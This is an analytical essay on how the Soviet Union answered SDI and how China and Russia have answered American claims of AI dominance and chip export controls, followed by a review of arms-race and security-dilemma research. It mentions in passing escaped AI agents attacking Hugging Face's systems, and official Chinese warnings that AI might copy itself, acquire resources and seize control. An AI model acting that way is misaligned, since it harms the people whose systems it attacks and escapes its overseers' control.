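Reagan's speech seems to have had little immediate effect on Soviet weapons programmes. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none was related to SDI. That August, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended its tests of anti-satellite weapons. But it had been working towards such a ban before Reagan spoke.

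The Soviets responded much faster to a weapon that the United States had actually tested. In 1984 the US Air Force twice tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks after the second test, Moscow approved a similar weapon for its MiG-31.

Scientists and military officers also examined whether SDI could work. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of its most exotic weapons, such as lasers that could destroy missiles, were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviets had abandoned their own large missile-defence laser programme in 1978 after disappointing results.

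In July 1985, after Washington had given SDI an organisation and a budget, Soviet defence companies and ministries persuaded the Soviet leadership to approve two huge research programmes. These were meant to make a missile defence technically possible by 1995, without committing anyone to build it. Many of the projects were older ones that needed money, and one programme included the Mir space station. The ministries used Reagan's speech to argue for projects they already wanted, much as American AI companies have used fear of China.

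### Cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield

SDI was more important in arms control negotiations. The Soviet Union walked out of talks in late 1983 over new American missiles in Europe, and agreed a year later to return. Some people credit SDI with bringing it back, but Podvig disagrees because Soviet negotiating positions had hardly changed since 1983. He thinks SDI obstructed cuts that Moscow already wanted, because Moscow was reluctant to reduce its missiles while the United States might be building a defence against the rest.

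In October 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI research in the laboratory. Reagan refused, but offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously, because the Americans would not even share milking machines. He withdrew his offer of cuts, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

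Two days later, the Soviet leadership ordered faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. By July 1987 the ministries had proposed a set of countermeasures:

- **During launch**, missiles would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them. They would also rotate and carry heat-absorbing material, so that a laser could not easily burn through. Some could split into as many as ten separate upper stages, giving the defence more targets.
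- **In space and during descent**, missiles would release decoys along with warheads that could manoeuvre or glide.
- **Against the shield itself**, the Soviet Union would use interceptors to destroy the satellites it depended on.

Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviet Union only had to make SDI ineffective, not match it. It left most of the measures at the planning stage because it would need them only if arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences.

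The Soviet space laser Skif shows how much priorities had changed. In 1985 the government was rushing to launch a test version. By early 1987 it had cancelled every experiment that might look like a weapons test, and the leadership approved the launch only at the last moment. A software error then prevented the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which probably spared Gorbachev diplomatic embarrassment. Work on its successor stopped within months.

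Later in 1987 the Soviet Union stopped making SDI a major issue in the negotiations and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig thinks countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to do this. That can only be part of the explanation, because Gorbachev had already separated those missiles from the dispute over SDI in February, before the ministries presented their plans.

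### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Others think SDI forced Soviet leaders to make concessions by convincing them that their economy could not support another technological arms race. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes it played some part in the end of the Cold War. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but there is other evidence for the argument. Gorbachev was worried about the cost of the military, and he cared enough about SDI to let an extraordinary deal collapse over it.

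Podvig argues that the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) cost little. The most expensive projects had begun before SDI, and most of the new ones never got beyond research on paper. He finds that shifting money from the military to the civilian economy did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. SDI mainly helped those in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race.

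This evidence is strong on what the Soviets built and spent, but weaker on what their leaders feared. Kataev worked on the defence industry, so his papers cannot show all of Gorbachev's thinking. Soviet officials' memories are contradictory, with many saying that they soon saw SDI's limits but also that it worried the leadership. Although SDI added little to the Soviet budget, it may have strengthened Gorbachev's belief that the country needed to reform.

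The evidence is stronger against the narrower claim that SDI would discourage the Soviets from investing in missiles. Podvig (2013) points out that SDI led Moscow to start several projects to build missiles that could get through such a shield. Some of these projects outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers tested a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as part of its response to new American missile defences.

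### What carries over to AI

The Soviet Union copied the bomb, found cheaper ways around SDI and made negotiations harder, but it neither submitted to the American lead nor attacked to end it. Soviet forces had no good way to destroy American bomb factories in the 1940s, and Soviet leaders didn't expect either technology to leave them helpless. China, by contrast, might be able to sabotage American data centres, and would have more reason to try if it expected AI to be much more decisive than the early atomic bomb. Ferguson thinks China might instead move against Taiwan to gain control of its chip factories.

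The Americans tried and failed to hide the Manhattan Project, while the Soviets hid their progress towards a bomb well enough to mislead the CIA. According to Burr, Moscow kept its bomb secret partly to avoid provoking an American build-up, which followed when Washington found out. A country that is catching up in AI may have the same reason to stay quiet. If so, the lack of Chinese boasts about superintelligence is only weak evidence that China isn't trying to build it.

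In the 1940s the American government owned the bomb and could decide what to say about it. Private American companies now develop the most powerful AI and advertise its abilities to attract customers and investors, so a president who wanted to reassure Beijing could not control the message. News coverage may also alarm rivals. Ferguson thinks that reports about AI in the 2026 war with Iran almost certainly exaggerated its importance and frightened America's adversaries anyway, though he gives no direct evidence of how those governments reacted.

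AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Soviet spies could steal the design of a bomb, but not the plutonium. A thief who stole an AI model would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they are much harder to produce than uranium is to find, so controlling them may delay a rival longer than Groves's uranium purchases did.

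Finally, no single test would prove that a country had decisive AI. The National Security Archive describes how an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Within weeks Truman could tell the world that the American nuclear monopoly was over. An AI system leaves no such evidence. A company can keep its best model private, and good test results may not show what the model would do in a war.

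In this respect AI is more like SDI, since a rival has to judge whether a promised capability is possible before anyone has demonstrated it. Velikhov's commission could do this because SDI had a specific task, and physics limited how a laser or interceptor could perform it. Chinese scientists could make similar judgements about AI that tracks submarines or guides drones. But they could not use the same methods to assess a claim that superintelligence will invent whatever weapons its owner needs, and Chinese engineers could not prepare cheap countermeasures without knowing what those weapons would be.

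## How China and Russia have answered claims of AI dominance since 2017

Outsiders do not have access to what Xi Jinping, China's leader, tells his colleagues in private, so they have to judge China's response from what its officials say in public, what its government does, and how soon it acts after an American claim or restriction.

### Who speaks for China

Chinese sources vary in authority, though foreign news reports often attribute a columnist's or professor's words to "China". Xi's speeches and ministry statements are official, and an article signed by a minister in a government magazine is nearly so. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and *People's Daily*, its main newspaper, print what the leadership wants people to hear or at least tolerates, but an article in either doesn't necessarily announce a policy. *Global Times*, a state-owned tabloid, is usually harsher than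 the diplomats. Academics and think-tank staff may know what officials think, but they can't commit the government to anything.

One blunt Chinese reply to American claims of AI dominance came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he told a conference in Malaysia, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He suggested that China's control of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and weapons, could limit America's ability to turn AI into military power. Gao does not speak for the government, so his remark is evidence of what Chinese commentators argue, not of government policy.

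### The 2017 plan and the chip controls

China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, about six weeks before Putin spoke to the schoolchildren, so it can't have been a reply to him. Two events in 2016 probably influenced it. In March, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which has a huge following in China, and in October the Obama administration published its own plans for AI research. The Chinese plan noted that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to increase their national competitiveness and security.

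In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. If he is right, China would have wanted to lead in AI whatever Americans said about it.

In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. The historian Harold James, in *人工智能大赌局* ("The Great AI Gamble"), compares this with Trump's statement to the United Nations in 2026 that whoever has superintelligence wins. James thinks both leaders have come to believe that control of AI brings almost absolute power. Xi claimed much less than Trump, though, because a country can gain the initiative without being able to dictate to anyone.

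By then Washington had begun to restrict Chinese technology companies, including the equipment maker Huawei, which it put on an export blacklist in 2019. Cai Cuihong, quoted by Fudan University, argues that the three administrations since 2017 have differed in emphasis but have all assumed that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

The controls of October 2022 went much further. They barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. They also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and the help Americans could give Chinese factories in using them. Nvidia responded with a chip for China that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on it. Washington closed this loophole a year later. Since then, Chinese companies have continued to find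 ways round the rules, by buying slower chips, smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and Washington has responded with new rules.

China's first response to American chip controls was slow and mild. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and that summer it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It reacted much faster at the end of 2024, banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December, the day after the United States announced new chip controls.

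China's drive to make its own chips predates these controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its industrial policy the next year. But Chinese AI companies still preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy worse ones at home. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, according to Business Recorder's *China slams US 'bullying' over new warnings on Huawei chips*. Huang had an interest in making this argument, because he wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell to China.

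The controls have also had the effect Washington wanted. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that a shortage of computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions. It also found that Beijing's industrial policy wastes some of the chips China has by allocating them inefficiently. Huang and RAND could both be right, since controls can slow Chinese AI for several years while helping create a Chinese chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

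### Rival rules and rare earths

Three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese government can't have worked out this proposal in three days. Shanghai holds the conference every year, and Xi Jinping had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. But the American plan gave Li a good contrast, and many people read his proposal as an answer to it.

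A more serious confrontation began in September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, adding thousands of firms. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products that contained even traces of Chinese material, and Beijing would review case by case any sales for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. China was thus prepared to use its strongest position in the supply chain against American AI.

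Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100% and controls on "any critical software". China's commerce ministry defended its recent steps as necessary and defensive, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site Головне в Україні (*Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*). The ministry said its controls were not a ban and that it had notified other governments in advance.

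Later in October, Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, and both sides shelved their new measures. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting its minerals. Stalin had no comparable way to hurt American industry in the 1940s. Because China can threaten serious harm without using force, attacking American data centres is less attractive for as long as the threat works.

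### Mythos, Xi's speech and Chen's article

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws in software on its own, and restricted access to it. Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.AI claimed to have matched it. The episode resembles the Soviet reaction to the American anti-satellite tests of 1984, because a specific capability drew a quick and specific response.

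It also strengthened the Chinese case for open models. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect and adapt an open model for defence, according to NDTV's *Explained*, a syndicated Reuters report. In July, for example, Hugging Face used a Z.AI model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. State media treat the size of Chinese open models as a matter of national pride. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, praise Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest in the world.

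American messages to China were hard to reconcile when Trump and Xi met in May. Trump said that China could buy certain chips. During the meeting Anthropic published *2028*, which advised tightening controls and locking in a lead. Afterwards Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that America must preserve its dominance in some areas and that it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy and overtake it. Fudan University recounts these events together, so at least some Chinese scholars read a company's policy paper alongside official statements.

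Xi gave the most authoritative Chinese answer in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should always remain under human control and asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". He was referring to export controls, though he didn't name the United States. In effect, he was describing a security dilemma. In September Sun Lei, one of China's envoys to the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

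On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, published a long article in the internet regulator's magazine. He called AI the "main arena of global technological competition" (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and concentrate on applications. China Daily's English-language report, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), presented the article mainly as a call for safety measures.

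Chen listed six main risks. The first was that "hostile forces" would use fake images, bots and AI-written text to wage "cognitive warfare" against the Party's rule. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose controls on technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems, as The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports.

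Chen therefore worried about what a leading country would do with its lead, but he described something well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. His emphasis on foreign plots may partly reflect his job, since a security minister gains money and authority when the Party worries about such plots.

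Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but it did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and there is no sign that he timed it as a reply. A *Global Times* editorial did reply directly, calling Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook for containing China and "sustaining Washington's dominance", according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman also dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering".

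Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) describes both parts of China's position. Chinese regulators had been warning since September 2024 that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. They updated that warning the same day the spokesman complained of fearmongering. Beijing accepted that the technology was dangerous but rejected a remedy that would leave China behind.

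### Talks in September, new controls in November

China and the United States had also been preparing to talk. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Министр госбезопасности Китая заявил об опасностях ИИ для страны*, mentioned reports from July that they would hold their first official consultations on AI safety under Trump. Axios reported that after Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called these talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

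If escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if Beijing believed the message. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* described the channel only as a US proposal, so it is unclear how much of it existed by then.

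On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips outside China. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report their shipments.
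- Suppliers need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China.
- Existing data centres have 90 days to get approval. Some recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

The rule threatened a large part of China's supply of advanced computing power. IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of that supply from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. Investors expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI's shares fell 6.8%, while those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9%.

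China responded officially within a day. The commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also asked for talks (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Both ministries said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, and neither mentioned superintelligence or American claims about winning.

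Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* also quotes a Shanghai academic who blamed the rule on domestic pressure and power struggles in Washington. There was some evidence for this, as Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for delay, and the Treasury had directed Commerce to write the rule. Such infighting may make the rule seem less threatening, because the rule looks less like part of a plan for domination, but it also makes American promises less useful. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to".

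Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to the Chinese record, they agreed to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase seems to mean steady relations in general, not only nuclear stability. Xi repeated that humans must stay in control of AI. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should remain involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the Chinese record adds little detail.

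*Qiushi* had published its warning about an "intelligence explosion" three days before the summit. The article said that AI might then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. But the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion, and the article did not propose slowing down. State media had already published similar concerns. *Superintelligence development* (2026), published by China Daily in February, carried an interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should come first. The newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own.

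A week after the summit, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to the Chinese intelligence services, accused unnamed countries of using technological superiority to contain their rivals. He made the accusation on the front page of the newspaper published by the Party's training school for officials. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wanted China to depend less on foreign technology, stockpile strategic materials and prepare for the worst. This is advice for a government that expects more restrictions, regardless of what its leaders say at summits.

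### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that scarce resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". Official documents support this. The government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion in value to other industries, mainly through uses such as manufacturing, health care and robotics. RAND describes the discussion in Beijing as less abstract than Washington's talk of a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

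Beijing also spreads its AI spending widely, across an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, a national network to share computing power, and many local laboratories and pilot zones. A crash programme for superintelligence would probably concentrate the best chips and engineers in one or two projects.

Some people in China are dissatisfied with this approach. In October 2026 people online shared claims that 55% of China's AI use, measured in the units of text that models process, went to short dramas and video, while 58% of America's went to programming, research and business automation. They complained that China had again turned gunpowder into fireworks. *People's Daily* answered that AI competition was a marathon and that China's focus on applications was its strength, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】人民日報：警惕「中國AI跑偏論」，中國AI前景光明* (2026). The newspaper probably defended the strategy because influential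 people doubted it.

Chinese companies are becoming more ambitious than the official strategy. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, an NBC News report, treats this as a sign of change. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

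These statements require some of the same caution as American ones. Z.AI and Alibaba are listed companies, and promises of a great breakthrough can raise their share prices. Chinese researchers are also frank about what they lack. At a summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent named the machines that print advanced chips as a main bottleneck, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He also said that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems and can usually master a method within months once someone else has proved it works.

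On this evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state mainly wants useful AI that is made in China and widely adopted. The competition with the United States is real, but it is not yet a national race for a decisive advantage. It could become one fairly quickly, and outsiders might not notice at once. The companies already have the goal, and the government could give them chips, electricity and money if it concluded that being second was dangerous.

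### Russia

Russia has made bold statements about AI but has had little means to act on them. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2019. In 2023 Putin called a monopoly by foreign systems in Russia unacceptable and complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture. Since then he has sought partners among the other large developing countries, including China. Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex build their own language models. But Russia has no factory that makes advanced chips, Western sanctions have limited its imports since 2022, and many of its programmers have left.

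Russia has relied on other weapons to make up for its lag in AI. In March 2018, six months after saying that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Putin presented a new heavy missile, a gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. He described them as an answer to American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. Russia announced further tests of the cruise missile and the torpedo in October 2025. In Ukraine it has also used cheap drones, jamming and cyberattacks, none of which requires the best AI.

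These weapons would serve the same purpose against an American AI lead as against a missile shield, although Putin did not present any of them as a response to AI and several of the programmes are older than the current excitement about it. A country that expects to lose a technological competition can instead spend its money on remaining able to threaten the winner. If American claims about tracking submarines and intercepting missiles become more credible, Russia is more likely to add weapons of this kind than to compete in building AI models.

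### Did Beijing respond to words, chips or its own plans?

| American step | Chinese response | Delay | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Trade complaint, then measures against Micron and on metals | 2 to 9 months | The controls |
| More chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on sales of three metals to the United States | 1 day | The controls, with a response already prepared |
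| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | 3 days | Earlier plans |
| Rule on subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Controls on rare earths | 10 days | The rule, with a response already prepared |
| Mythos, spring 2026 | Pressure on Chinese companies to match it | Unclear | A demonstrated capability |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Criticism by *Global Times* and the foreign ministry | 1 to 2 days | The essay |
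| Rule on rented chips, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day | The rule |

China has usually answered American restrictions by imposing or threatening its own, and American statements by issuing statements. Amodei's essay only partly fits this pattern, because it also asked for tighter export controls and Chinese critics concentrated on that request. The speed of a response is also unreliable evidence of its cause, since China must have already prepared any measure it announces within a day or two. In those cases, the American step explains the timing of China's measure better than why China prepared it.

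The reasons officials give are no more conclusive. A government that wants to appear reasonable will call its measures defensive and blame the other side's latest action. It has little reason to admit that a speech about superintelligence frightened it, because that would reveal weakness and might encourage its rival. Chinese leaders' silence about decisive advantage could mean that they don't believe in it or that they don't want to discuss it.

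China's response to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip comes close to separating the effect of American statements from that of export controls. In July 2025 the United States relaxed its controls and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only America's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. The *Financial Times* reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that this had contributed to the decision to discourage purchases.

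China tightened its policy after an American boast, even though the United States had loosened its own restriction. The evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed sources. Chinese officials also had other reasons to act, including a wish to help Chinese chipmakers and a proposal by members of Congress to put tracking devices in exported chips. But the remark also confirmed Beijing's suspicion that the United States wanted China to be dependent. A boast may have the most effect when it explains the purpose of a policy that the rival can already see.

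The American and Chinese governments have kept talking despite the claims of AI dominance and the export controls. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese and American experts have also continued to meet unofficially to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. Talks and restrictions have advanced together because both countries benefit from being able to recognise an accident, while withholding chips from China is meant to preserve America's advantage.

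The two tracks can still interfere with each other. Guo Shan thinks talks on AI safety became less likely in November, after a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China. The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*), shortly after a new Congress convenes. The MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, has been before Congress since April 2026. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably treat it as "a pretty big red line".

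## What research on arms races and the security dilemma has found

The AI rivalry between China and the United States is a single, recent case, but political scientists have studied many older rivalries to learn whether building up arms deters an opponent or provokes it. They have counted disputes going back to 1816, run experiments on how people judge a foreign power, and built mathematical models of arms races. Most of this work concerns weapons rather than what governments say about them.

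### Two ways to misjudge a rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars begin. In the *deterrence model*, an aggressive state attacks because its opponent looked weak or gave way. In the *spiral model*, two states that mainly want security frighten each other and answer each threat with another until they fight.

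According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, war results from a similar mistake in both the deterrence model and the spiral model. A government wrongly expects a policy to make the other side comply, and the policy leads to war instead. The mistaken policy is a concession in the deterrence model and a threat in the spiral model. Whether a tough policy prevents war or causes it may therefore depend on what the rival wants.

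British leaders of the 1930s had learned from the First World War to avoid needless conflict with a frightened Germany. They treated Hitler's demands as limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis (1978) writes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this policy was well designed for a Germany content with its position, but helped destroy Europe because the actual Germany was not content.

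People who want a commanding American lead in AI use the reasoning of the deterrence model, while those who fear a first strike use that of the spiral model. Neither model provides a way to determine whether the Chinese government fits its assumptions.

Jervis thought that states grow more suspicious the more they stand to lose from being cheated. Around 1950, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A government that agrees with the opponents can wait to see what its rival does, while one that agrees with the supporters has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The boldest claims about AI put governments in the supporters' position, because they imply that coming second would be disastrous for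 any state.

Fear of coming second can also narrow the choices officials consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

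In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The first condition affects arms races through cost. Suppose two states buy forces that can both attack and defend, and each can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. If the first state spends an extra $100 million, its rival restores its security with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and so on until their combined extra spending levels off at about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, the responses run to $150 million, $225 million and $338 million, and keep growing until one state runs out of money.

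If striking first brings a quick victory, states have to react fast to a rival's new weapons, because the war would be over before they could build enough weapons to catch up.

The second condition matters because a state that buys purely defensive equipment can protect itself without alarming anyone. Fortifications are the usual example, since they can't move into a neighbour's territory. Russia also built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made an invasion in either direction harder to supply.

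Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | The security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often manage it |
| They look different | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; build-ups give warning | Safest |

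Jervis thought that most of history was closest to the top right of this table, and that Europe before 1914 resembled the top left. Europe's leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Stephen Van Evera, another scholar of the causes of war, considers how to control such "illusions of offense dominance" an urgent question, and admits that their roots are obscure.

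It is hard to tell whether an AI system will be used for attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an army exploit them. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to design drugs or drones. Some military technologies are easier to classify. Jervis wrote that submarine-launched missiles threatened nobody's ability to retaliate, because they were too inaccurate to destroy most military targets and couldn't help find other submarines. Equipment for hunting submarines did threaten that ability, and a state content with its position could choose not to develop it. That choice reassures rivals less if the same general AI system can do research for both threatening and unthreatening uses, since the government could start a submarine-hunting programme at any time.

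On the first condition, AI has probably not changed the overall balance between the nuclear powers. Jervis regarded secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to a defensive advantage because neither side gains by attacking, even though neither can block an attack. As long as both can retaliate, the United States and China are in the top right of the table. Anyone who claims that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is implying that they are moving to the top left. They may already be closer to the top left in cyberwarfare, though an attacker's advantage in breaking into networks is not the same as the ability to conquer a country.

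### When arming is the right choice

Even a peaceful state may need to arm. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Charles Glaser distinguishes between a greedy rival, which wants more than it has, and an insecure one, which is afraid. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's forces and show resolve. The same policy may make an insecure state more afraid and so worsen the problem.

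Glaser had applied this reasoning to races in "When Are Arms Races Dangerous?" (2004). He argued that a state should build up its forces if its circumstances leave it no safer policy. If war follows such a build-up, the circumstances are to blame. The race itself is dangerous when a state arms although restraint would have made it safer, for example because it exaggerates the threat or because an arms industry controls its policy. Restraint is safest where defence has the advantage and offensive weapons are easy to tell from defensive ones, since holding back then does little to reduce the state's security and gives the rival some evidence of its motives.

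A claim about AI could affect this choice even if the state learns nothing new about its rival. Suppose that being weak against a greedy rival would do the state 100 units of harm, and that provoking an insecure one would do it 50. The state should arm if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is above one in three (50 ÷ 150). If the claim convinces it that being behind would mean permanent subjection, a harm of 1,000 units, it should arm at any chance above about 5% (50 ÷ 1,050).

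But the rival may believe the same claim, which would make provoking it more dangerous too. If the harm from provoking it also rose tenfold, to 500, the threshold would return to one in three. People who cite the stakes of AI as a reason to race have usually raised only the first number, not the harm from provoking the rival.

### Do arms races end in war?

*Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), by the political scientist Michael Wallace, appeared to show that serious disputes between great powers were far more likely to end in war when they followed an arms race. Wallace examined 99 such disputes. He measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that a high score was meant to show that both sides were arming rapidly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

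Critics soon found problems with both the index and the cases. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 20% and the other's by 5%, the product is the same as when both grow by 10%. According to Miller (2025), who reviewed the dispute for his students, Wallace also never made his measurements public, and others could not reproduce them.

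An even bigger problem was that Wallace counted each pair of states separately, so a single world war supplied many of his examples. Once Germany was at war with Russia in 1914, for instance, its wars with France and Britain became much more likely. Wallace even counted the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in August 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. A statistical test that treats these cases as independent will greatly overstate how certain the result is.

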